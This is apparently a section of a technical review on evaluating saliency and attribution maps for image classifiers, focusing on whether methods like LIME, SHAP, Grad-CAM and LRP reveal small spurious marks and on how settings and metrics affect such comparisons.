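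### The horse photographs again

Clark and colleagues question the best-known success of attribution maps, the finding that a classifier relied on a source tag in the PASCAL VOC horse photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues found this with LRP, whose maps for the Fisher vector classifier highlighted the lower left corner. If LRP highlights watermarks whether or not a network has learned from them, those maps were poor evidence that this classifier relied on the tag.

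That criticism doesn't affect the conclusion about the classifier, because Lapuschkin and colleagues also cut the tag out and pasted it onto a car. They made an LRP map for the deep network too, and it highlighted the horse and rider instead of the tag. If visibility alone determined LRP scores, both maps should have highlighted the tag. The difference between the maps is only limited evidence against the visibility explanation, since the two classifiers are very different.

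A highlight can be weak evidence that a network relies on a feature. Suppose that one network in ten relies on a timestamp in its X-rays, and that maps highlight the timestamp for 90% of the networks that rely on it and 60% of those that don't. A highlight then raises the probability of reliance from 10% to only 14%. A user can learn much more by covering the timestamp or pasting it onto X-rays that lack it. Pasting also helps to distinguish a shortcut from a suppressor, because a shortcut should push many different images towards the same class.

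### Looking for an unknown mark

A user can run these checks only on a mark they know about. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help when the user doesn't know what to look for. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In each task, they altered the images of one class by adding a small hospital tag, vertical stripes or a slight background blur.

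They confirmed the effect by adding the mark to images the network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of these images switched to the class associated with the mark, they counted the network as relying on it. In the normal networks they trained for comparison, fewer than 10% switched.

Adebayo and colleagues tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, but not LIME or SHAP. The table shows how closely the maps of marked images resembled an ideal map that highlights only the mark, as measured by the structural similarity index. The index is 1 for identical images, and they treat 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5–0.7 as moderate.

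| Method | Bone age, relies on tag | Bone age, normal network | Dogs, relies on tag | Dogs, normal network | Bone age, relies on blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.13 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they often highlighted it in normal networks too. In the dog task, the plain gradient even came closer to the ideal map for the normal network. As in the watermark experiment, a single highlight is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on the feature.

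The maps almost completely failed to show the blur. Unlike the tag, the blur covers a large area but is hard to see, so small size doesn't explain this failure. The failure suggests that the methods work best on marks with clear edges, which a user would be more likely to notice anyway.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the two kinds of network on images without the tag. In the bone-age task, the similarity between the two networks' maps was 0.75 for guided backpropagation and 0.35–0.39 for the other methods. Most of these scores count as weak similarity on their scale, so the maps did differ. They still conclude that the maps would not alert a user to the problem. A user normally has no clean network for comparison, and a map of an untagged image can't highlight the tag.

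The user therefore has to look at enough images to find some that contain the mark. If about one in five images contains it, as with the source tag on the horse photographs, 14 random images give a 95% chance of including at least one with the mark. If only 2% of images contain it, the user needs 149. If the map also misses the mark half the time, the user needs 299 for the same chance of seeing it highlighted at least once.

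Adebayo and colleagues add that the user must look at the map for the class associated with the mark. If a timestamp raises the score for "cancer", a user who looks only at maps for other classes may miss it.

They also found that automatic segmentation of the tagged images made the tag a separate patch in only 25% of the examples. If LIME used these patches, it would blur or split the tag in the rest.

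### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that the similarity measure in this experiment is hard to interpret. They built a simple example with a known correct map and used the measure to score several artificial maps. A perfect map got 1, but pure noise got 0.965. How much a difference of 0.1 on this scale matters may therefore depend on the task.

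They instead trained a second classifier to predict from a map whether the network it came from relied on a planted mark. The marks included a small square in the top-left corner, and the maps came from Integrated Gradients. For each mark, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't, and kept 30 of each kind for the final test, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

For the square, the second classifier was right 80% of the time on a dataset of simple flat shapes and 100% on a dataset of coloured 3D scenes. On the 3D scenes, it was right even for images that had no square and belonged to classes unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues report that people could see no obvious sign of the square in these maps.

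So a map can contain evidence of a shortcut without highlighting it. This result doesn't yet help someone with one network and an unknown shortcut, because the second classifier learned from many networks with exactly the same planted mark and may not detect the signs of a different one.

### How people use the maps

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model. Only some knew that the classifier might rely on an irrelevant signal.

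Participants who saw SmoothGrad maps gave a median rating of 4 to a normal classifier and 3 to one that relied on such a signal, whether or not they had the warning. Those who saw only the predictions gave the second classifier a 4. The maps seem to have made people slightly more cautious, but a rating of 3 is neutral, so they didn't reject the classifier.

The only group that did so had the warning and used TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user specifies. The group's median rating was 2. This result probably shows more about the value of knowing what to test than about attribution maps, because TCAV can only test for a signal that somebody has thought of.

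Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and LIME in an online experiment with 166 graduates in information or communication technology. Each participant saw maps from only one method. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, they saw three photographs with their maps and estimated how accurately a ResNet-50 recognised that class. They then predicted which of six further photographs it would classify correctly.

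| Method | Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | Wrong predictions about single photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 | 37% |
| Guided backpropagation | 20.3 | 39% |
| LIME | 21.3 | 40% |

Grad-CAM users estimated accuracy significantly better than both other groups. They also made significantly better predictions about single photographs than LIME users, but not than guided backpropagation users. The differences were small, and every group saw maps, so the experiment can't show whether any of the methods helped. *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers* (Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns, 2025) found that saliency maps contain too little information to explain a network's accuracy, which may be why users' errors were so large.

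Participants' satisfaction and trust were about the same for all three methods. Guided backpropagation scored best on four of the seven mathematical measures that Kares and colleagues calculated, but its users did not do best. So neither users' satisfaction nor a map's score on such measures is a good guide to how much people learn from the map.

The task involved ordinary objects with no hidden mark. Grad-CAM's broad highlights may be easy to interpret when checking whether the network has found the dog, but their breadth is a disadvantage when the evidence is 12 pixels wide.

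### Pooling many maps

Nobody can carefully inspect hundreds of maps for a mark that appears in only a few. One solution is to group the maps automatically, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did. For the horse photographs, this revealed four strategies in the Fisher vector classifier: one based on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the source tag. The tag produced two groups because its position differed between portrait and landscape pictures.

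Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, point out that grouping maps by position could split up a mark that moves around. Their Segment Attribution Tables group the scores by what the highlighted region shows. A separate program finds named parts of each image, such as "eyes", "mane" or "watermark". The score of part i is the average of the map A over its Z_i pixels:

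ā_i = (1/Z_i) Σ A(x, y)

The method then takes the absolute value, ranks the parts within each image, and averages the scores or ranks over many images.

This method is well suited to small features because it divides by the number of pixels. The 12 by 12 mark in the earlier noisy gradient map would come first in the table, because its pixels scored ten times as high as the rest. A mark could still rank lower if its dark and light strokes had scores of opposite sign, which would cancel in the average.

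Hinns and Martens tested the tables on networks that distinguished horses from zebras. They placed a watermark in a random corner of some zebra photographs and varied how many training photographs had it. The table clearly showed the watermark's influence once about 15% of the zebras in training were marked. The usual test, which measures accuracy after adding the watermark to test images, showed little effect until the share passed 25%.

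The test images were the same for every network, yet the watermark rose in the ranking as it became more common in training, which also gives some reason to think that maps reflect training. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, however, the networks trained without watermarks gave the watermark the highest scores. The experiments used different versions of LRP and different measures. In the zebra test, the watermark was also a more reliable clue because it never appeared on a horse.

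The zebra test made the search easier than it would be in practice because every image used for the table had the watermark, even though it was rare in training. If only 2% of those images had it, an average over all of them would mostly hide it. Hinns and Martens therefore also calculate an average over only the images in which the program detects the part, which would keep a rare watermark near the top.

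They also told the program to look for a watermark. The program can choose the parts itself, but then the table depends on whether it detects the mark. A faint timestamp that it misses won't have a row, however highly the maps score it.

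## Which settings must be equal before the methods are compared?

Running LIME or SHAP means choosing, or accepting defaults for, how the image is divided, how many times the model is run, what colour replaces hidden regions and what colour scale displays the result. These defaults differ between software packages, so differences between LIME and SHAP results often reflect the defaults rather than the methods.

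### How much the settings matter

In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) split masking methods into their components and tested over 300 combinations of these. The components were ways to divide the image, choose which regions to hide, soften the edges of the masks and turn the network's outputs into scores. The tests used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three standard networks, and required close to a billion model runs.

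In this study, "LIME", "SHAP" and "RISE" refer only to the formula that turns outputs into scores. LIME and SHAP fit a weighted sum to the outputs, while RISE gives each region the average output over the copies that show it. The table gives the average quality of the maps (higher is better), measured by covering each image's regions in order of importance and recording the network's confidence.

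| Masked copies | Choice of copies | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Random | 6.8 | 6.8 | 16.0 |
| 50 | Fewest or most regions hidden first | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| 400 | Random | 24.1 | 22.3 | 22.9 |
| 400 | Fewest or most regions hidden first | 15.6 | 17.3 | 15.0 |
| 4,000 or 8,000 | Random | 25.8 | 24.0 | 25.6 |
| 4,000 or 8,000 | Fewest or most regions hidden first | 18.2 | 18.8 | 17.8 |

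The number of random copies changed which formula scored best. With only 50, LIME and SHAP did far worse than RISE, but with 400, LIME was slightly ahead. With thousands, the three formulas scored within 1.8 points of each other.

The collapse at 50 copies probably happened because the weighted sum had about as many unknowns as there were copies. Each image had about 49 regions, and the sum had a weight for each region plus a constant. Such a sum can match all 50 outputs almost exactly, so any unusual output for a masked image distorts the weights. An exact fit also stays the same however much each copy counts, which would explain why LIME and SHAP got the same score. Pihlgren and Främling used ordinary least squares, but the standard LIME software uses ridge regression, which should make the collapse less severe.

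SHAP's usual software starts with copies of the image that have almost nothing or almost everything hidden. Compared with using random copies, this lowered SHAP's score by about 5 points at the two larger budgets but raised it by 6.5 points at the smallest.

How the image was divided also mattered more than the formula. Averaged over the other settings, LIME scored 14.9 with a plain grid and 17.4 with SLIC superpixels. It reached 18.2 when smoothing blended the scores of neighbouring regions into each pixel's score. With the same division and smoothing, the LIME, SHAP and RISE formulas never differed by more than 1.4 points.

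This is strong evidence that settings can decide a comparison, but it doesn't show which settings suit a small feature. The photographs show ordinary objects, which often cover several regions. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, each grid cell is 32 pixels wide, much larger than the 12 by 12 pixel mark. The softened masks might not fully remove the mark. If the software hid only the cell around it, a mark at the centre would keep about a quarter of its contrast.

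The LIME and SHAP formulas may also differ more on a small mark than on a whole object. When a segment border cuts through a mark that the network recognises only as a whole, LIME gives the pieces much lower scores than SHAP does.

### Region size

In *SWAG*, Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues changed LIME's patches but kept its formula. They measured deletion scores, where lower is better. On the VGG16 network, LIME with its default patches, Grad-CAM and XRAI all scored 0.105, and RISE scored 0.116. LIME scored about the same with colour-based SLIC patches (0.107), but improved to 0.082 when the patches grouped pixels with similar gradients. That improvement was larger than any difference between the four methods.

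Whether a method passes or fails can also depend on the patches. In *AttributionLab* (2023), LIME passed both versions of a faithfulness test when its patches came from SAM, a neural network that outlines objects. It failed one version with quickshift patches and the other with Felzenszwalb patches.

Large regions combine a small mark with its surroundings, while small regions are more likely to split the mark and require more masked copies of the image. LIME and Kernel SHAP should therefore use identical regions, in at least two sizes, and researchers should report how many pieces the region borders split the mark into. Researchers can include gradient maps in the comparison by adding up their pixel scores within the same regions.

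### Query budget

According to Hartley and colleagues, LIME typically uses 1,000 runs per image and RISE uses 4,000 or 8,000, depending on the network. A comparison with these defaults gives RISE four to eight times as many runs on the same image.

Running time is a poor substitute for counting runs, because the faster method in one study can be the slower one in another. On VGG16, a LIME map took Hartley and colleagues 5.8 seconds and a RISE map took 13.2. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, LIME averaged 1.5 seconds and RISE averaged 0.7.

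A single budget can favour one method, as the results with 50 copies show, so it is better to test each method at several budgets, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000 runs, and plot the results. For gradient methods, the count should include backward passes. Any extra runs can be used for additional noisy copies in SmoothGrad or additional steps in Integrated Gradients. Researchers should repeat any method that uses random copies, because a small mark may appear on one map and not on the next.

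### Baseline or fill-in

In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) tested the effect of changing only LIME's fill-in. Their version, LIME-G, replaces the usual grey with the output of an inpainter, a neural network that fills gaps with plausible content. They kept LIME's formula, its 50 patches and its 1,000 copies.

On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, changing only the fill-in produced modest gains. The error in locating the object fell from 28.05% to 26.55%, and the deletion score improved from 0.1355 to 0.1171.

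This may be partly because grey patches create patterns of their own. A ResNet-50 classified about 20.5% of LIME's grey-patched copies as a jigsaw puzzle, a maze or a hen-of-the-wood mushroom. In some cases, the probability of the correct class was close to zero whichever patches were grey. LIME then had almost no variation in probability to fit, and its map changed with the random seed.

LIME-G's maps were more consistent between seeds on average than ordinary LIME's. Its advantage was clearest on scenes, close-ups and tiny objects, while ordinary LIME was more consistent on birds and medium-sized objects. This is encouraging for small features, but a consistent map can still fail to show the decisive feature.

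An unrealistic fill-in can also remove a feature very effectively. Agarwal and Nguyen covered the bird in 1,000 photographs and checked how often another network still recognised it:

| Fill-in | Birds still recognised |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

The noise fill looked the least natural but left the fewest recognisable birds. In the remaining cases, the network may have used the background or the outline of the filled area, so the percentages may not measure only what was left of the bird.

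Inpainting might restore the small mark it is meant to remove. For example, an inpainter trained on a hospital's X-rays might paint the timestamp back into the corner, where timestamps usually are. Inpainting also adds time that a count of model runs leaves out. At the 0.2 seconds per image that Agarwal and Nguyen report for images 512 pixels wide, filling 1,000 copies would take more than three minutes.

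Integrated Gradients also depends on the baseline, as *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) illustrates.

All methods that need a baseline or fill-in should use the same one, as far as their designs allow. If the mark was planted, researchers can test the fill-in in advance by covering the mark with it. The classifier's output should then match its output for the same image without the mark. But researchers shouldn't use the unmarked image itself as the baseline when comparing methods, because it differs from the test image only at the mark and so reveals the mark's location.

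### Class and output

Nishankar and colleagues used every method to explain the predicted class, which treats the methods equally. But a mark may show up only on the map for the class it indicates, so in a test with a planted mark, every method should explain that class.

Methods can also differ in whether they explain the class score or the probability calculated from it. Agarwal and Nguyen applied LIME to the probability, while Grad-CAM normally starts from the class score. Suppose a two-class network gives an X-ray a score of 9 for "cancer", measured as the lead over the other class. Covering the timestamp lowers the score to 5, and covering part of the lung lowers it to 1. Measured by the score, the timestamp has half the effect of that part of the lung. But the probability falls from 0.9999 to 0.993 with the timestamp covered and to 0.73 with the part of the lung covered, so measured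 by probability, the timestamp has about a fortieth of the effect.

*Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* (Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) points out that a probability depends on the scores of all the classes. It can therefore help explain why the network chose one class over another. If a mark raises the scores for "cancer" and "pneumonia" equally, a map of the cancer score will highlight it, even though it doesn't help the network choose between them. In a two-class test, the difference between the two class scores is a good output to explain because it captures this choice and, unlike a probability, doesn't flatten near 0 and 1.

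### Absolute or signed scores

Nishankar and colleagues took the absolute value of every map before scoring it, which does not treat the methods equally. Grad-CAM has already set its negative values to zero, so evidence against the class adds to the other methods' maps but not to Grad-CAM's.

Whether to keep the gradient's sign also depends on the images. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that absolute gradients gave clearer pictures on ImageNet. A dark ball on a bright background can have a negative gradient because brightening the ball would make it harder to recognise. On handwritten digits, which are always white, positive gradients alone were informative. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues warn that ignoring the sign can make maps of two very different networks look alike.

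Colour images also need a rule for combining each pixel's red, green and blue scores. Captum's display function adds the three scores before taking the absolute value, while Hartley and colleagues took the largest of the three absolute values. Suppose a network detects a red stamp by subtracting the average of green and blue from red. The signed gradient at each pixel of the stamp is then 1 for red and −0.5 for each of the other two. These add up to zero, so Captum's display would leave the stamp blank, while the other rule would give it a score of 1.

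Researchers should combine the colour channels in the same way for every method and keep the signs of the attribution values until the last step. If the comparison includes Grad-CAM, which normally discards negative values, scoring only the positive values from the other methods treats them all the same way. Image features that count against the class then need a separate test.

### Smoothing and output resolution

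Smoothing the maps can reverse the ranking of two methods. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) joined four photographs of different classes into one image and measured how much of a map's positive score fell on the correct photograph. Grad-CAM clearly beat Integrated Gradients, but on a VGG19 network, Integrated Gradients did better than Grad-CAM after its maps were blurred.

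The most successful blur had a standard deviation of about 64 pixels. A blur that wide works well when the target is a photograph 224 pixels wide, because positive and negative noise cancel over a large area. But it would spread more than 99% of a 12 by 12 pixel mark's score outside the mark.

A narrower blur could help with a small mark. If the background scores fluctuate independently around zero, averaging over 12 by 12 pixels makes the fluctuations about twelve times smaller and leaves the centre of the mark unchanged. This works only on signed scores, because noise can't cancel once every value is positive. Researchers should test each method with the same blur widths, including no blur, and choose the width on separate images.

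Rao and colleagues also argue that a fair comparison must use the same layer of the network. Grad-CAM usually explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer, which is easier than tracing the answer back to the pixels. When they applied Integrated Gradients and gradient times input at that layer, both located the right photograph about as well as Grad-CAM.

Comparing the methods at the last layer removes Grad-CAM's advantage, but also the fine detail needed to show a small mark. It is therefore worth scoring each map twice, once at its original resolution and once after summing its scores within each cell of a coarse grid shared by all the maps.

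The noisy gradient map from earlier, in which the mark's pixels scored 1 and the other pixels averaged 0.1, shows why. If the map were divided into cells of 32 by 32 pixels, the scores in a cell containing the whole mark would total 232, compared with about 102 in each of the other cells. The map would have low precision but would still lead a user to the right place.

Nishankar and colleagues warn that coarse maps can also look more selective than they are. LIME scored highest for concentration in their benchmark, but they attribute this partly to its large patches.

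### Colour scale and clipping

Identical scores can produce very different pictures, depending on the colour scale. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues found that a simple scale with brightness proportional to the score showed only about the top 500 pixels of a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image. In one example, those pixels held 7.7% of the total score, and showing 80% would have required about 150,000 pixels.

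Smilkov and colleagues report that a saliency map may look almost entirely black if its scores are not clipped. Clipping, the usual remedy, gives every score above a limit the same full colour. They set that limit at the 99th percentile.

Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues compared clipped and unclipped maps of the same Integrated Gradients scores for retina photographs. For one photograph, the unclipped map left out many microaneurysms and small haemorrhages that the clipped map showed. Yet across 87 photographs, ophthalmologists preferred the unclipped maps about two to one. The unclipped maps missed important features more often but highlighted fewer irrelevant ones.

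A second test compared the clipped maps with outlines drawn around the highlighted areas. The ophthalmologists preferred the outlines, again by about two to one, but the outlines missed important features more often. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues suspect the cause is the clean-up step, which removes small stray spots before the software draws the outlines. Such a step could easily delete a small decisive feature such as a timestamp.

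A clipping rule that works for whole objects can hide a small mark. In the noisy gradient map, clipping at the 99th percentile puts 502 pixels at full brightness. Only 144 of them belong to the mark, and the other 358 are background pixels that now look just as bright. If the background scores follow a bell curve, the average background pixel also rises from 10% to about 30% of full brightness.

Captum's default rule shows this mark more clearly. It gives full colour to the highest scores that together make up 2% of the total. The mark alone holds 2.8%, so the limit for full colour stays at the mark's score and the average background pixel stays at 10% of full colour.

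Zero must also have the same position on every map's colour scale. In Zennit, another explanation library, the default scale for signed maps isn't symmetric around zero, so a score of zero can get a different colour on each map (*Visualizing Results*, Zennit documentation).

Researchers should calculate numerical results before any clipping or clean-up. In tests with people, all maps should use the same clipping rule, the same overlay and a colour scale with zero in a fixed place. Printing the actual scores beside the colours helps people recognise when the software has stretched a map with almost no signal to full brightness.

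### Should the defaults count?

A good argument against matching all these settings is that most users don't match them. Hartley and colleagues ran the original versions of LIME, RISE and XRAI "to ensure fairness", and a method that finds the timestamp only after expert tuning is not much help to a doctor who runs the software as installed. Tuning can also give a method information that users lack. A researcher who planted a 12 by 12 mark knows what patch size to choose, unlike someone looking for an unknown mark.

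Pihlgren and Främling argue, on the contrary, that comparing original implementations leads to questionable claims that one method is better than another. They cite the study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues as an example. That study's poor results for Kernel SHAP and LIME, both run with default settings, may hold for the software but not for the formulas.

LIME's default settings also differ between implementations. The original software scores superpixels, while Captum's version scores single pixels unless the user changes the setting. Two researchers could both test LIME with default settings and reach opposite conclusions about small marks.

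The two positions concern different questions, so a study should report two comparisons. A comparison with default settings shows whether someone who installs the package and runs it is likely to see the mark. It should name the package, the version and the SHAP algorithm, since several very different algorithms are called SHAP. Researchers should leave the defaults alone even if they look unsuitable, because they are part of what the user gets.

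A comparison with matched settings shows whether one way of calculating scores finds small marks better than another. For masking methods, it can need little computation, because researchers can run the network once on a shared set of masked copies and apply the LIME, SHAP and RISE formulas to the same outputs.

Some settings are part of the method. Kernel SHAP, for example, needs nearly complete and nearly empty copies of the image, which random sampling almost never produces. The Partition Explainer chooses its regions as it goes, so giving it fixed superpixels would turn it into a different method. Researchers can let each method choose regions or copies in its own way, and match the number of runs, the fill-in, the output and the display. They can choose any remaining settings on separate images with marks of several sizes, trying the same number of options for each method.

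If SHAP finds more marks than LIME with default settings but not with matched settings, a LIME user doesn't need to switch methods. Changing the patches or the number of copies may be enough.

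## Which scores and test images can register a small feature?

Researchers usually score attribution maps on photographs in which the object fills much of the frame. Some of the scores they use barely change when a map misses a small mark, and others are low even when the map leads the user directly to the mark.

The 12 by 12 pixel mark shows how. Suppose the classifier outputs 1 if at least 100 of the mark's 144 pixels are visible, and 0 otherwise. Here are five possible maps of the same 224 by 224 image:

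- an exact map, which gives the mark's pixels a score of 1 and all other pixels 0
- a superpixel map, which divides the image into 60 equal patches, gives 1 to the 836-pixel patch that contains the mark, and gives 0 to the rest
- a noisy map, in which the mark's pixels score 1 and the others average 0.1
- a buried map, in which 4,874 irrelevant pixels score slightly higher than the mark and the rest score 0, so the mark is only just in the top tenth
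- a random map

### Share of attribution, overlap and the pointing game

The share of attribution is the part of the map's total score that falls on the mark. If a_i is the score of pixel i,

share = Σ_(i in mark) |a_i| / Σ_i |a_i|

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) uses the name "energy-based pointing game" for measuring the share of a map's total attribution that falls inside the feature. If the feature covers 0.29% of the image, a random map gets 0.29%, so a share of 20% may sound poor but is about 70 times chance. For an object that covers half the image, even a perfect map gets only twice the chance level. Shares for features of different sizes therefore mean little without their chance levels.

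Very different maps can also have nearly the same share. The noisy map has 2.8% and the buried map 2.9%, but the mark is obvious in the noisy map and invisible in the buried one.

Intersection over union (IoU) is the overlap measure from the chest X-ray tests. For a highlighted area H and a mark M,

IoU = |H ∩ M| / |H ∪ M|

The superpixel map picks exactly the right patch, but its IoU is 144/836, or 0.17. Small position errors also lower IoU more when the target is small. A 12 by 12 box placed four pixels too far left has an IoU of 0.5, while the same error on a 120 by 120 object gives 0.94. A common test counts a box as correct only if its IoU is above 0.5, so the smaller box fails.

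IoU also needs a rule for which pixels count as highlighted. *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination* (2021) counts every pixel above the 70th percentile. If the background scores vary even slightly, about 15,000 pixels qualify, and no map of the mark can score more than 0.01. According to the paper, IoU can also be too high for a map that covers a large target and misses several small ones. If an image contains a 50 by 50 lesion and two 12 by 12 marks, a map of the lesion alone scores 0.90.

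Kim and colleagues avoid a fixed percentage by highlighting as many pixels as the object contains. With 144 pixels highlighted, the noisy map would get an IoU of 1. But they found that this version of IoU tends to leave out scores on irrelevant objects, because the cut-off removes them.

The pointing game uses the same hit rate as the chest X-ray tests, hits / (hits + misses), but considers only the map's highest point. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) enlarged every target by a 15-pixel margin to be fairer to maps only seven cells wide. This makes the mark's target area about twelve times larger, but increases the area of a 120 by 120 object by only about half. TorchRay, the software used for the pointing test in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), applies the same margin by default.

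Their results also show that the pointing game needs a simple baseline. On PASCAL VOC photographs, always pointing at the centre of the image hit the object 69.5% of the time, and plain gradient maps of a VGG16 network hit it 76.0%. On a "difficult" subset, these rates fell to 42.6% and 56.8%. Objects in that subset could still cover almost a quarter of the image, which is 87 times the area of the mark.

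Ties are another problem, because every pixel in LIME's top superpixel has the same score. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports that Quantus, a popular evaluation library, counts a hit if any of the tied pixels lies on the object. On a vision transformer, LIME's hit rate was 0.897 under this rule and 0.693 when one tied pixel was drawn at random. Kernel SHAP's hit rate fell from 0.961 to 0.833 with the same change. The effect would be much larger for the mark, where the superpixel map always scores a hit under the Quantus rule but only 17% of the time with a random draw.

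On/off masks have no single highest point, so *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) adds up masks of several sizes and blurs the result. The smallest mask covers 1.8% of the image, about six times the area of the mark, so the highest point could easily fall beside the mark.

### Deletion, insertion and the size of the steps

Deletion and insertion, which the tests of LIME and SHAP used, don't need an outline of the target. If f is the classifier's output, the formulas are

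deletion = average over s of f(image without its s highest-scoring pixels)

insertion = average over s of f(image with only its s highest-scoring pixels)

Removing pixels one at a time gives the exact map a deletion score of 0.001 and the superpixel map 0.005. Both values are excellent, even though five-sixths of the patch highlighted by the superpixel map is irrelevant, so blur barely affects the deletion score. Telnoff and colleagues also point out that neither score measures whether the highlighted regions mean anything to a human reader.

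Even a random map can score well on deletion. If the classifier needs all 144 pixels of the mark, random removal damages the mark after 0.7% of the image on average. The random map then gets a deletion score of 0.007, nearly as good as the exact map's. Insertion distinguishes the two maps. Random insertion restores the whole mark only at the very end, so the random map again gets 0.007, while the exact map gets 0.997.

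*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) describes a related problem in real networks. It compared attribution-based removal with random removal and concluded that the output falls both because information is removed and because pixels are isolated from their neighbours.

Removing pixels one at a time would take 50,176 runs of the classifier per image, so researchers remove them in batches. With ten equal batches, the first contains 5,018 pixels, 35 times as many as the mark. The exact map and the buried map both rank the mark's pixels in that first batch, so both get a deletion score of 0.05.

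Batches this large are common. Pihlgren and Främling measured the output at ten points as they removed from 0% to 100% of the image, so their first batch was a ninth of the image. *Playing the Network Backward* used 96 batches of about 520 pixels, each still more than three times the size of the mark.

Doubling the total number of pixels removed at each step would solve this. The totals would run from 72, 144 and 288 up to 36,864, and then the whole image, so the test would need only eleven runs besides the one on the original image. With the exact map, the mark is gone by the first measurement. With the buried map, it disappears between 4,608 and 9,216 pixels.

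### ROAD and Symmetric Relevance Gain

ROAD (Remove and Debias) compares two orders of removal. One starts with the most important pixels and the other with the least important:

ROAD = average over k of [f(least important k removed) − f(most important k removed)]

Other studies had found that different removal tests produced conflicting rankings. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* then proposed filling the gaps left by removed pixels with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels, so that the network reacts less to the shape of the gaps.

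Domeniconi and colleagues calculate ROAD with k at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the image. The smallest of these settings removes about 10,000 pixels, 70 times the size of the mark. Any map that ranks the mark in the top fifth of pixels therefore gets a perfect score of 1, provided the blend erases the mark.

Symmetric Relevance Gain (SRG) also combines the two orders, but averages over the whole range from nothing removed to everything removed. Removing the least important pixels first produces the same images as insertion, in reverse. With the same fill-in for both, the formula is therefore simply

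SRG = insertion − deletion

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff proposed SRG in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (2024) because rankings of explanation methods depended so much on how the test removed pixels. They tried 40 combinations of fill-in, region size and network on 100 ImageNet photographs. Removing the most important regions first gave 17 different rankings, and removing the least important first gave 23. SRG gave seven, which differed only among neighbouring or low-ranked methods.

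According to their explanation, if removal in random order gives an average output of R, deletion can improve on a random map by at most R, and insertion by at most 1 − R. For the classifier that needs all 144 pixels, R is 0.007, so deletion can barely distinguish a good map from a random one. SRG averages zero for a random map and can reach 1 whatever the value of R.

But SRG doesn't fix the problem of large steps. In their final comparison, Blücher and colleagues divided each image into 25 regions, each about 14 times the size of the mark. Shapley values scored 0.47 when they used the same fill-in as the test and 0.40 with the worst alternative, compared with 0.25 for the plain gradient and 0.23 for Integrated Gradients. These scores are good evidence about which methods rank large regions correctly, but they provide little evidence about how the methods handle a 12 by 12 mark.

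The table gives all these scores for the five maps. For IoU, a pixel counts as highlighted if its value is more than half the maximum.

| Map | Share | IoU | Pointing game | Deletion, single pixels | Deletion, ten steps | ROAD | SRG, single pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 1.00 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Superpixel | 17% | 0.17 | 1 or 0.17 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.98 |
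| Noisy | 2.8% | 0.98 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Buried | 2.9% | 0.03 | 0 | 0.098 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Random | 0.29% | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |

ROAD and ten-step deletion separate only the random map from the others. SRG does register that the mark is buried, but its score of 0.80 still looks good, even though the map would be useless to a person.

### Trivial maps and the Waldo test images

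An uninformative map can easily do well on some scores, even when the object is large. For example, Average Drop multiplies the image by the map, scaled from 0 to 1, and measures how far the network's confidence falls. A map that is 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged, so it gets a perfect score.

ADCC was meant to prevent this by adding two more measures. Complexity is the map's average value, so it penalises maps that highlight everything. Coherency is the correlation between the original map and a new map of the multiplied image. ADCC is the harmonic mean of the three:

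ADCC = 3 / [1/Coherency + 1/(1 − Complexity) + 1/(1 − Average Drop)]

Domeniconi and colleagues built an uninformative map called HalfCAM, which is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. Multiplying a photograph by 0.5 only darkens it, so the network can often still recognise the object. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, HalfCAM scored about as well as real methods on both Average Drop and ADCC.

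Their own score, ARCC, replaces Average Drop with ROAD:

ARCC = 3 / [1/Coherency + 1/(1 − Complexity) + 1/ROAD]

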